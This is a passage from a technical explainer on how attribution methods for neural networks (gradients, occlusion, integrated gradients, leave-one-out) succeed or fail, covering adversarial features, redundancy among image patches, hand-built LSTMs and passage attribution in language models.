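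To test this, they took photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and picked a random target class for each. They perturbed each photograph until a standard network assigned it to the target class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the labels look wrong. Yet a new network trained on these images classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent by guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that also occurs in real photographs of the target classes.

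In a harder version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave all images of one class the same wrong target. The visible content of the images then consistently predicted the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would do worse than chance on the test photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. This is strong evidence that some adversarial directions follow real patterns, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful.

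Others dispute what kind of patterns these are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, that a network should be able to learn good general representations from the patterns alone if they are as useful as ordinary image content. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position, that many of the fragile patterns look meaningless on their own but are entangled with ones that people recognise.

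*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whether an attack uses a pattern in the data or a quirk of one network depends partly on the size of the step. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting points and gave them the same adversarial images. If the copies' outputs also changed strongly, the attack had probably used a pattern in the data. If they barely changed, it had exploited a quirk of one network, which the paper calls an *adversarial bug*. Many successful attacks with small steps exploited bugs, while most attacks with larger steps used patterns in the data.

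They supported this distinction by applying random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to the images. Images from an ordinary attack kept their false label 95.1 per cent of the time. Images designed to fool only one network returned to their original label 85.7 per cent of the time. The method assumes that separately trained networks learn similar patterns, and Crawford and colleagues accept that this assumption will fail for some architectures and datasets.

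### Directions that the data leave free

A gradient can also point in a direction in which natural images don't vary. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and only some small changes to a photograph produce another plausible photograph. Researchers think of the plausible images as a curved surface, the *data manifold*, and call the directions of plausible change at one image its *tangent space*.

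The two features that always match show why a gradient need not follow this surface. The data vary only along $(1,1)$, but the function $x_1^2$ had the gradient $(2,0)$, which is $(1,1) + (1,-1)$. The $(1,-1)$ part points toward inputs that never occur, so the training data don't constrain the slope in that direction. Only the part of a gradient that lies along the data reflects the correlation between features.

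Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how large that part is. They used a generative model to produce 1,024-pixel digit images, each of which can vary locally in only 10 known directions. They projected each gradient onto those directions and divided the length of the projection by the length of the gradient. A random vector would score about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$. The gradients of a standard network averaged 0.31, and gradient times input averaged 0.40.

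The gradient is thus related to the data, but mostly points off the surface. At a ratio of 0.31, the part off the surface is 95 per cent as long as the whole gradient. Good accuracy doesn't prevent this. During training, the ratio rose quickly at first and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also prove that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients entirely off the surface for almost half of its inputs.

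These measurements are compatible with the CIFAR-10 experiments. A direction can contain a faint pattern that predicts the class and a large component that the data never constrained, and an attack can use both.

### What adversarial training changes

*Adversarial training* adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data and keeps generating new ones as the network changes. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, it cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the kind of noise. The noise results fit the coin-toss calculation, in which random changes mostly cancel.

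The gradient also changes, and Bordt and colleagues found that the average ratio on their digits rose from 0.31 to 0.68. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) connects the two effects with a theorem. For very small random noise, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface equals the share of the network's response that comes from the off-surface part of the noise. At this scale, making a network less sensitive to unnatural changes is therefore the same as turning its gradient towards natural ones.

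Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that it still favours natural directions because the network must classify real images correctly, which preserves sensitivity along the surface. They also find that too much robustness training can harm accuracy and the appearance of the gradients.

The clearer gradients of an adversarially trained network don't explain the original network any better, because the two networks are different. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to stop a network from relying on useful but fragile patterns. If a standard network does rely on them, an accurate explanation of it has to include them, however meaningless they look. Crawford and colleagues could still manipulate the predictive patterns of a robust network trained on CIFAR-10, although this took steps of about 32/255 of the pixel range.

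### Large gradients where there is no evidence

People often assume that the pixels with the largest values in a gradient map mattered most. Hooker and colleagues introduced a test of such maps in 2019 called *ROAR* ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on what remains and records how far accuracy falls. Retraining keeps accuracy from falling merely because the network was never trained on images with deleted areas. The table columns below raise the question of how retraining affects what importance means.

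In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) turned this into a comparison called *DiffROAR*. They ranked pixels by the absolute size of their gradient and made two versions of each dataset, one keeping only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image and the other only the bottom $k$ per cent. They retrained a network on each version and subtracted the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels. A positive result means that the pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class, and a random ranking gives zero on average.

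For standard deep networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever $k$ was below 40 per cent, meaning that the pixels with the *smallest* gradients were the more informative ones. Simpler networks gave a positive result on photographs of house numbers but did no better than chance on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks gave clearly better results on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training increased the difference.

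DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may not be what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, *BlockMNIST*, in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains an uninformative square with lines through it. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged.

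That last check is a joint occlusion, and it correctly shows that the network doesn't need the block. Yet standard networks had large gradients in both blocks, while robust networks had large gradients only in the block with the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to *feature leakage*, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where other images have their evidence. When they always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' gradients marked only the top block. The simplest example has two features. In each case, one of them is $1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, and the other is 0. The function $x_1 + x_2$ classifies every case correctly. At $(1,0)$ its gradient is $(1,1)$, but setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 1, while setting the second to zero changes nothing. For a similar dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues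 prove that there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large everywhere the evidence could appear and zero where it never appears.

As with the loan applicant's missed payments, the gradient is correct, because raising the second feature would raise the output. Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) make the same distinction between sensitivity and importance in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?* and report that gradients don't necessarily find the features that matter for a prediction.

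In its original form, ROAR suggested that several popular gradient methods did no better than random rankings. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) dispute this part of the case against gradient methods and attribute the result partly to negative scores. If the test deletes pixels from the highest score downwards, it leaves those with large negative scores in place. These pixels often lie on the object itself, so a retrained network can recognise the object from them.

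Cai and colleagues instead compared accuracy after keeping the highest-scoring pixels with accuracy after removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. They retrained only the network's final layer. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves. Higher values are better, and a random ranking would score about zero.

| Images and network | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
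|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, small convolutional network | 26.01 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 20.03 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 21.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.84 | 21.50 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.02 | 3.31 |

Integrated gradients' scores recover on most of these networks, but the plain gradient's score stays near or below zero on every set of photographs. The objection about signs doesn't apply to DiffROAR either, because Shah and colleagues ranked pixels only by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign.

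### Why gradient maps look noisy

Even when a photograph shows one large object, a plain gradient map often looks like scattered dots. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) attribute this to differentiation. They break the network's function down into waves of different frequencies, where frequency means how quickly the output varies as a pixel's *value* changes. Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency, so the gradient amplifies rapid variation. Methods that average over changed inputs reduce that rapid variation. Frequency in this sense is different from how fine the detail is across the picture, though Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the two tend to go together.

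A function of one pixel shows the size of the effect:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01, but the slope, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. Moving the pixel from 1 to a baseline of 0 lowers the output by 1, give or take 0.01. The ripple barely affects single occlusion because occlusion averages the slope over the whole distance to the baseline. If each pixel has its own ripple, neighbouring pixels can have gradients of very different sizes and opposite signs, which produces the scattered dots.

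*SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, removes much of this variation. But the amount of noise determines which frequencies remain. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that changing the amount of noise can reverse the ranking of two pixels when the method averages squared gradients.

The ripple also makes a single gradient less reliable for predicting the effect of an attack. A step of 0.007 is longer than a whole wave, so an estimate from the starting slope may be far off even for that small change. Stronger attacks therefore take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Crawford and colleagues used 100 steps per image.

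The gradient is the right tool for testing whether many small, coordinated changes can alter a prediction. The useful result is how often the label changes for a given $\varepsilon$; a ranking of pixels adds little. In the invented example, if the weights are all about the same size, the top 1,000 values in that ranking contribute only 0.07 to the total shift of 10.5. To find the evidence in a picture, it makes more sense to hide whole regions, as Shah and colleagues did when they blanked the uninformative block.

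## Hiding parts of an image, where one patch can stand in for another

Shah and colleagues could blank the uninformative block of a BlockMNIST image because they knew where it was. In an ordinary photograph, we don't know in advance which region is informative, so the usual test is to hide a patch at each position in turn.

### A grey square moved across the picture

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether an image classifier identifies the object in a picture or relies on its surroundings. They covered part of the picture with a grey square, recorded the classifier's output, and repeated this with the square in other positions. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the square as moving in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom. The recorded changes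 in output form a heat map.

*Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) points out that the colour at each position on the map gives the result when the square covers that position. The map is easy to misread because, if it shows the probability of the correct class, the lowest values mark the most important regions.

Covering parts of an image with a square works well as a test when the evidence is in one place. If the score for "dog" falls when the square covers the dog and stays the same when the square covers the grass, the prediction depends on the dog. A gradient can't support that conclusion directly, because it describes the effect of changes far too small to remove a dog.

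Researchers also use occlusion maps to check faster methods. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) did this for Grad-CAM, which uses gradients but scores regions instead of pixels. Grad-CAM starts from the network's last convolutional layer, where each channel roughly maps the locations of some pattern. It averages the gradient of the class score over each channel, multiplies the channel by that average, adds up the channels and sets negative totals to zero. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps looked very similar to occlusion maps and took far less computation.

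Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps was only 0.254. The three existing methods compared with it scored lower, between 0.168 and 0.220, so Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network. Their conclusion treats the occlusion map as correct, but one photograph has many occlusion maps, and any of them can miss evidence.

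### Larger squares, different maps

Ancona and colleagues made several occlusion maps of one photograph, using a different size of grey square for each. The maps concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

Part of this could happen without interactions. If the effects of the pixels add, a large square's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, so the large-square map is a blurred copy of the small-square map, and blurring removes scatter. A better check for interactions is to add up the scores of the small squares that fill a large one and subtract the large square's score. This is the interaction measure from the table of small functions. A negative result means that, on balance, the small squares can replace one another.

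Suppose a dog's head and its body are each enough for the network to recognise the dog. Hiding only one barely changes the network's score for "dog", so a map made with small squares may mark neither as important. A larger square that covers both produces a large drop in the score. This method doesn't work if the two regions are at opposite ends of the picture, because the square would also cover everything between them.

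The last step of a classifier can create redundancy by itself. Suppose a network computes a score of $-2 + 5a + 5b$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if two regions are visible and 0 if hidden, and converts the score to a probability with the sigmoid function. The probability is 0.9997 with both regions visible, 0.953 with one and 0.119 with neither. Hiding one region lowers the probability by only 0.047, while hiding both lowers it by 0.880. Hiding one region lowers the score by 5 and hiding both lowers it by 10, so the regions do not interact in the score. Occlusion maps are therefore worth making from the score as well as from the probability.

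Large squares also give less detail. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) tested squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide on a network that marks flooded areas in 512-by-512-pixel radar images. The largest squares had the greatest effect on the prediction, but each covered a sixteenth of the image. When a square covered both a narrow river and its banks, the score could not show which mattered. Segments that followed the outlines in the image reduced this problem, especially when they were about as large as the structures of interest.

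### Sharing the output between features

*Integrated gradients*, which the first section mentioned as an answer to saturation, also gives redundant features a share of the output. It moves all the features from their baselines to their actual values at the same rate and averages each partial derivative along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

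The formula for single occlusion is the same as for integrated gradients, except that only feature $i$ changes. With a black baseline, integrated gradients brightens the whole photograph evenly. Its scores always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, a property called *completeness*.

For the product and the redundant pair, both features equal $\alpha$ at each point on the path. The derivative of $x_1x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages one half. The derivative of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ is 1 until the sum reaches 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that, so it also averages one half. The table compares these results with the effects of hiding one feature and of showing one feature while the other stays at its baseline. The numbers are the same for both features.

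| Function | Drop when one is hidden | Output when only one is shown | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the sum: $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Product: $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Redundant pair: $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Single occlusion gives redundant features a score of zero and counts shared effects more than once. Integrated gradients fixes both faults. In the study-room example, it gives the book 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each. These scores add up to the output of 5, while the single-occlusion scores add up to 9.

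But the method gives the same scores to opposite interactions. A score of one half doesn't show whether a prediction would survive a sticker over one region. The sticker would destroy the prediction if the model computed the product, but change nothing if the regions were redundant. Hiding each feature and then showing each one alone distinguishes the three functions.

The equal shares also depend on the symmetry of these functions. In $\min(1, 3x_1 + x_2)$, either feature alone still produces the full output. But the sum reaches 1 a quarter of the way along the path, so integrated gradients gives ¾ to $x_1$ and ¼ to $x_2$.

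### The empty middle of a zero

Ancona and colleagues compared the two methods on a small convolutional network classifying a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, while single occlusion did not. Empty pixels could get a nonzero score because the background was −1, the strokes were 1 and the baseline was 0, so removing a background pixel turned it grey.

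Integrated gradients gives a plausible result here, since an empty middle is a sensible clue for a zero. Ancona and colleagues tested its ranking against the one from single occlusion by removing pixels one at a time, from the highest score down, and tracking the network's output for "zero". For about the first 20 removals, the ranking from single occlusion lowered the output faster. After that, the ranking from integrated gradients did better.

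They suggest that the white pixels in the middle can make up for one another, so that removing one matters little but removing several matters a lot. An invented example shows how this would produce the crossover. Suppose each of 20 stroke pixels adds 0.02 to the output, and the 60 middle pixels together add 1.8 if at least 40 of them are intact, and proportionally less if fewer are. Single occlusion gives each stroke pixel 0.02 and each middle pixel 0. Integrated gradients gives each stroke pixel 0.02 and each middle pixel 0.03, so it ranks the middle pixels first.

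After 20 removals, the single-occlusion ranking has lowered the output by 0.4 and the other ranking has not lowered it at all. After 40 removals, the single-occlusion ranking has still lowered it by 0.4, and the other ranking has lowered it by 0.9. Single occlusion identified the pixels that matter individually but gave no reason to remove the middle ones next.

### Why one score per pixel is not enough

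The zero is a single image, so Ancona and colleagues tested their explanation more widely with Sensitivity-n, the property defined in the first section. A method has this property if the scores of any $n$ features add up to the change in output when those features are occluded together. Single occlusion satisfies it exactly for $n = 1$, and integrated gradients does so when $n$ is the total number of features, because of completeness.

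No method in the comparison can satisfy the property for every $n$ on a nonlinear model. The proof starts with $n = 1$, where the property requires each score to equal that feature's single occlusion. If the property also holds for $n = 2$, the single occlusions of any two features must add up to their joint occlusion. Both examples violate this, because the single occlusions add up to 2 for the product and 0 for the redundant pair, while the joint occlusion is 1 in each case.

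One step of the proof assumes that every nonlinear model contains two features whose single occlusions don't add up to the joint one, but $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is nonlinear and has no such pair. At $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, single occlusion and integrated gradients both assign 1 to each feature, which satisfies the property for each feature alone and for the two together. Gradient times input assigns 2 to each feature and violates the property. The theorem still holds as a statement about all the methods together, but integrated gradients, like single occlusion, fails only when features interact.

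The experiments date from 2018 and used networks of that time on handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, larger photographs from ImageNet, and film reviews. For single occlusion, the correlation between summed scores and the effect of joint occlusion fell as the sets of features grew. Ancona and colleagues therefore recommend single occlusion for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients for effects that involve many features at once. DeepLIFT, the reference-input method from the first section, usually gave almost the same scores as integrated gradients, but it did less well on a film-review network that multiplies internal signals together.

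On Inception V3, the large ImageNet network, all the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Ancona and colleagues connect this to the noisy gradient maps described in the previous section.

These correlations are little evidence of what happens when whole regions of a photograph are hidden, because Ancona and colleagues drew the pixels for each set at random from the entire image. Removing a random tenth of the pixels leaves about 90 per cent of an ear or a wheel in place, so the test seldom removes all the evidence in one region while leaving the evidence in another.

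### Two patches built to be redundant

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) deliberately made two image patches redundant. They placed the patches on a background of random noise and adjusted the patches' pixels, without changing the network, until each patch alone produced the same output as both together. They did not include plain occlusion in their comparison, but replacing either patch with noise should leave the output nearly unchanged, so occlusion should give both patches scores of about zero.

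Khakzar and colleagues wanted an explanation to credit both patches equally. For each method, they correlated the two patches' total scores across the generated images. In a separate test, they used a *null* patch, which has no effect on the output whether or not the other patch is present. The last column gives the null patch's score as a share of all the scores, and lower values are better.

| Method | Correlation between redundant patches | Share given to a null patch |
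|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Plain gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| Extremal perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |

*Extremal perturbation* searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. When either of two redundant patches is enough, the method tends to mark one and leave out the other, which explains the negative correlation. This is the right result for finding sufficient evidence, but not for finding all of it.

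Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient as it passes back through the network, has the highest correlation. But it also gives a large share of the credit to the null patch, and Khakzar and colleagues warn that a method may credit both redundant patches only because it credits everything. Another weakness of the correlation is that a method could reach 1 while always giving one patch 90 per cent of the credit and the other 10 per cent.

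The low figure for integrated gradients fits the ¾ and ¼ example. Two patches can be equally sufficient at full strength and still affect the output differently as the image fades in from the baseline. The equal shares in the table of three functions are therefore a poor guide to what the method does in a deep network.

### Networks differ in how much evidence they can lose

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) measured how common redundancy is in real photographs, which the constructed patches don't show. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7 by 7 grid and blurred everything except a chosen set of patches. They then searched for the smallest sets that kept at least 90 per cent of a network's original confidence. Photographs usually had more than one such set.

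They then deleted patches from these sets one at a time and counted the partial sets that kept at least half the confidence. A network with many small sufficient sets is *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of several combinations of patches is enough, as in a logical "or". In a *compositional* network, confidence builds up from many parts and falls gradually as parts are removed.

| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Partial sets with at least half the confidence |
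|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older convolutional network | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2, with newer training methods | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T, newer convolutional design | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T, transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, transformer | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that traditional convolutional networks are more disjunctive, and that ConvNeXt and ordinary transformers are more compositional. The partial sets strongly support the claim about ConvNeXt and ordinary transformers. The claim about traditional convolutional networks fits ResNet50-C2 better than the original ResNet50, which had fewer sufficient sets than either ordinary transformer in the table. Larger sets also have more subsets, so size accounts for some of the difference between Swin-T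 and the ResNets.

The most surprising result concerns *normalisation*, the step that rescales activity inside a network, and size can't explain it. Jiang and colleagues trained two versions of a modified ConvNeXt. The version with layer normalisation, which rescales across channels, had 3,090 partial sets per image, while the version with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately, had only 673. Both had 9.31 sufficient sets of about 6.5 patches. The same change had a similar effect on a Swin transformer, so the gap isn't explained by the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Imitation also matters, as the last row of the table shows.

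How misleading single occlusion is should therefore depend on the network. Suppose an image has four patches, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each with a value of 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. An extreme disjunctive model computes $\max(ab, cd)$, so it needs either the first two patches or the last two. An extreme compositional model computes $(a + b + c + d)/4$. Hiding any single patch lowers the compositional model's output by ¼ but doesn't change the disjunctive model's. Hiding any two patches lowers the compositional model's output by ½, the sum of their single scores. In the disjunctive model, hiding the first two or the last two patches has no effect, but hiding any of the other four pairs lowers the output by 1. The single scores are all 0 in this model, so they can't distinguish the pairs that matter from those that don't.

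Jiang and colleagues did not compare single-occlusion scores across these networks, so this is an inference from their counts. The counts also suggest that small patches will often look unimportant in every network they tested. If some sufficient set leaves out a given patch, and showing more of the picture never lowers confidence, then hiding that patch can remove at most 10 per cent of the confidence. The second condition holds only roughly, because confidence was sometimes higher for a few patches than for the whole picture.

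### Choosing what goes in the gap

Hiding several regions together directly tests for redundancy, but it requires many runs. A grid of 49 patches has 1,176 pairs and about 563 trillion possible sets. *RISE*, a 2018 method, instead covers the image with many random masks and scores each region from the resulting outputs. Pihlgren and Främling varied the parts of this procedure in 2025. According to Schlegel and Hänsch's summary, the results suggest that the methods for dividing the image and sampling the masks can matter more than the method for turning the outputs into scores.

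A single score per region is still ambiguous with random masks. Suppose each feature is visible half the time. For the product, the average output is ½ when the first feature is visible and 0 when it is hidden. For the redundant pair, the averages are 1 and ½. The difference is ½ in both cases, the same as for integrated gradients. Distinguishing the two cases requires keeping the results for pairs instead of averaging them.

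Hiding more of an image makes it less like the training data. Jiang and colleagues cite a test in which removing half of the image regions at random cut ResNet50's accuracy to 0.1 per cent, while DeiT-S still reached 70 per cent. Some of ResNet50's drop could come from the holes themselves rather than from the missing evidence.

Schlegel and Hänsch show how much the choice of filling can matter. Their network labels each pixel of a radar image as water or background. They altered one patch at a time and measured how much the probability of water fell, on average, across the rest of the area the network had labeled as water. They compared five fillings, including the darkest value in the image, the average background value and the patch's own pixels in random order.

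Water usually appears dark in radar images, so filling a patch with the darkest value effectively added water to the scene. This made background patches appear the most important almost everywhere. When patches were filled with the average background value, water supported the prediction in some groups of scenes and counted against it in others. Shuffling the pixels mainly highlighted the boundary between water and land, because it keeps a patch's brightness but destroys its shape.

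To check the maps, Schlegel and Hänsch deleted regions from the highest score down and measured how well the predicted water still overlapped the reference labels, with 1 meaning perfect overlap. With maps made with the darkest filling, the overlap stayed near 0.8 through many deletions. In two of the five groups of scenes, it dropped sharply only after 85 to 95 per cent of the regions had been deleted. Maps made with the average background value did much better in the groups where they ranked water first. In one of these groups, the overlap fell to about 0.3 within the first 30 per cent of deletions.

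The check also has to fill the regions it alters. The first filling tried, random noise, made the network label every altered region as water, so the final version replaced water with average background and background with average water. The benchmark covers one network and 44 test images, so it can't show which filling is best for photographs, but it is good evidence that a single choice of filling can produce a misleading map.

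Patch occlusion is the right way to find which visible region a prediction depends on, provided the result holds for several patch sizes and at least two ways of filling the hidden patch. A low score shows only that the network can do without that region while the rest of the picture is visible. The region may be irrelevant or may have a substitute, which can be tested by hiding it together with possible substitutes or by showing small groups of patches on their own, as Jiang and colleagues did.

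## Words in a text, tested on networks whose workings are known

A surprising attribution score can come from either the method or the network, as with the ranking of molecular substructures. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, removed this ambiguity by setting every weight of the test networks by hand.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one symbol at a time and carries a memory $c$ forward. At step $t$ the memory changes by

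$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is new material from the current symbol. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory remains. Both gates are outputs of sigmoid functions, so they lie between 0 and 1.

### Four pairs of letters

The task uses strings of the letters a, b, c and d. The right answer is "true" if the string contains ab, bc, cd or dc in that order, with or without other letters in between. For example, acb is true and aaa is false. A letter matters only if it is part of one of these pairs in the string.

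Hao built two networks that solve this task perfectly. One keeps a count of each of the four letters and three more counts for the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier letter. After aaabbc, the letter counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the pair counts are 2, 1 and 0. The network outputs true if any pair count is above zero.

The other network simulates a finite-state machine, a device that is in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by rules. The network's memory holds only the current state and the latest letter. At every step, the forget gate clears the memory, and the input gate lets in only the state that follows from the previous state and the new letter.

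To compare attribution methods, Hao took 100 random strings with the answer "true", deleted the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no pair remained. The table gives the average percentage of each string that was deleted, so lower is better. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer.

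| Method | Counting network | State-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| Single occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Plain gradient (saliency) | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

On the state-machine network, the plain gradient, gradient times input and relevance propagation gave a nonzero score only to the last letter. Repeatedly deleting the top-scoring letter therefore shortens the string from the end. Removing every pair this way means deleting nearly the whole string, because a random string usually contains one within its first few letters.

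On the counting network, occlusion, gradient times input and relevance propagation scored about the same, given standard deviations of 12 to 14 points. The plain gradient did slightly worse than random. Each letter enters the network as four numbers, a 1 for the letter itself and three 0s for the others. Hao's saliency score adds up the derivatives for all four, including the three absent letters. In a simpler task, where a network compares the number of a's with the number of b's, the two derivatives are equal and opposite, so they cancel and every letter scores zero.

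### What a blank does to the memory

In the state-machine network, an earlier letter can influence the answer only through the gates. Hao's weights push the gates almost fully open or shut, which is another case of saturation. The slope of a sigmoid is 0.25 at its midpoint but only about 0.00005 ten units away, and the gradient for an earlier letter contains a slope like this as a factor for every later step. The gradient for the last letter does not shrink in this way because that letter also enters directly through $g_t$.

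Occlusion replaces the letter's four numbers with zeros. That makes $g_t$ zero, and since the forget gate has cleared the old memory, the whole memory becomes zero. A memory of zeros represents the machine's starting state, so the network processes the rest of the string as if nothing had come before. Occluding one letter here therefore has the same effect as jointly occluding that letter and everything to its left.

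This gives some wrong scores. In acb, blanking the c leaves only the b to read, so the answer turns false and the c gets credit, although it belongs to no pair. Deleting the c instead of blanking it would leave ab, and the answer would still be true. Occlusion nevertheless does well in the deletion test, because the earliest letter it marks is always the first half of a pair. The string still contains a pair after everything before that letter is removed, but not after the letter itself is removed too.

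Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the counting network and close to random on the state-machine network. Along the method's path, every letter is present at partial strength, but the state machine has rules only for whole letters. This may be why Hao could see no pattern in the method's scores for that network.

The experiment shows that gradients can fail in this way, but not how often they do, because trained networks may not have gates this extreme. The task also favors removal, because any string of the four letters is a valid input, while a sentence with a word missing may not be.

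### When either passage gives the answer

Occluding one feature at a time misses redundant features. In the string aacb, either a forms a pair with the b, so removing only one a leaves the answer unchanged. On the counting network, occlusion and gradient times input both assign zero to each a.

The gradient is no help because the second a saturates one of the network's gates. The total for a's controls this gate, which lets a later b count as part of a pair. With the settings Hao reports, the sum inside the gate's sigmoid is about 4 after one a, where the slope is 0.017, and about 34 after two, where the slope is below $10^{-14}$. The first a is enough to open the gate, so the two a's are redundant in the same way as the pair in the first section, but here in a network that does a task.

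The same thing happens with longer texts. Suppose a language model answers a question from two passages, and its probability of giving the right answer is 0.95 with both, 0.94 with either one and 0.10 with neither. For another question the model needs both passages, and for a third it needs neither because it learned the answer in training.

| Case | Both shown | One shown | Neither shown | Drop when one is removed | Gain from one alone | Drop when both are removed |
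|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Both needed | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Neither needed | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A passage is *necessary* if removing it loses the answer, and *sufficient* if it gives the answer on its own. In the first case each passage is sufficient but unnecessary, and in the second each is necessary but insufficient. Removing the passages one at a time (*leave-one-out*) can't distinguish the first case from the third, and removing both at once can't distinguish the first from the second. All the figures come from four runs of the model, because with only two passages, removing one is the same as showing the other alone. With three or more passages, removing one and showing one alone are separate tests.

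Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often the same fact appears more than once in real documents. In one of their examples, a survey result of 92 per cent appears in both a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in both on page 34. In their main sample from one benchmark, 19.5 per cent of the questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the place marked as the correct source.

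They took questions that a model had answered correctly when its input contained a copy of the marked source. They masked the marked source, and then every copy they knew of. Across four models, 76 to 94 per cent of the answers stayed correct after the first mask, but only 20 to 53 per cent did after the second. Each figure is based on only 25 to 32 questions, though the gap was large for every model.

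The answers that survived both masks are harder to interpret, because the model may have known or guessed them. The search may also have missed some copies, since in each benchmark human reviewers found copies in 2 of 15 questions that the annotation had listed as having none. Even a complete set of masks wouldn't show which copy the model read, which Yuan and colleagues treat as a separate question.

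Some methods divide the credit among the sources instead. *MaxShapley* (2025) reports better agreement with known sources than leave-one-out. A language model splits the answer into key points and judges which sources support each one, and the method computes the shares from those judgements. The shares therefore measure support for the answer, so a source can get credit even if removing it would change nothing. For teams of AI agents, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly finds that leave-one-out fails when every agent has a clone that can supply the same reasoning.

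### Asking the model which input it needed

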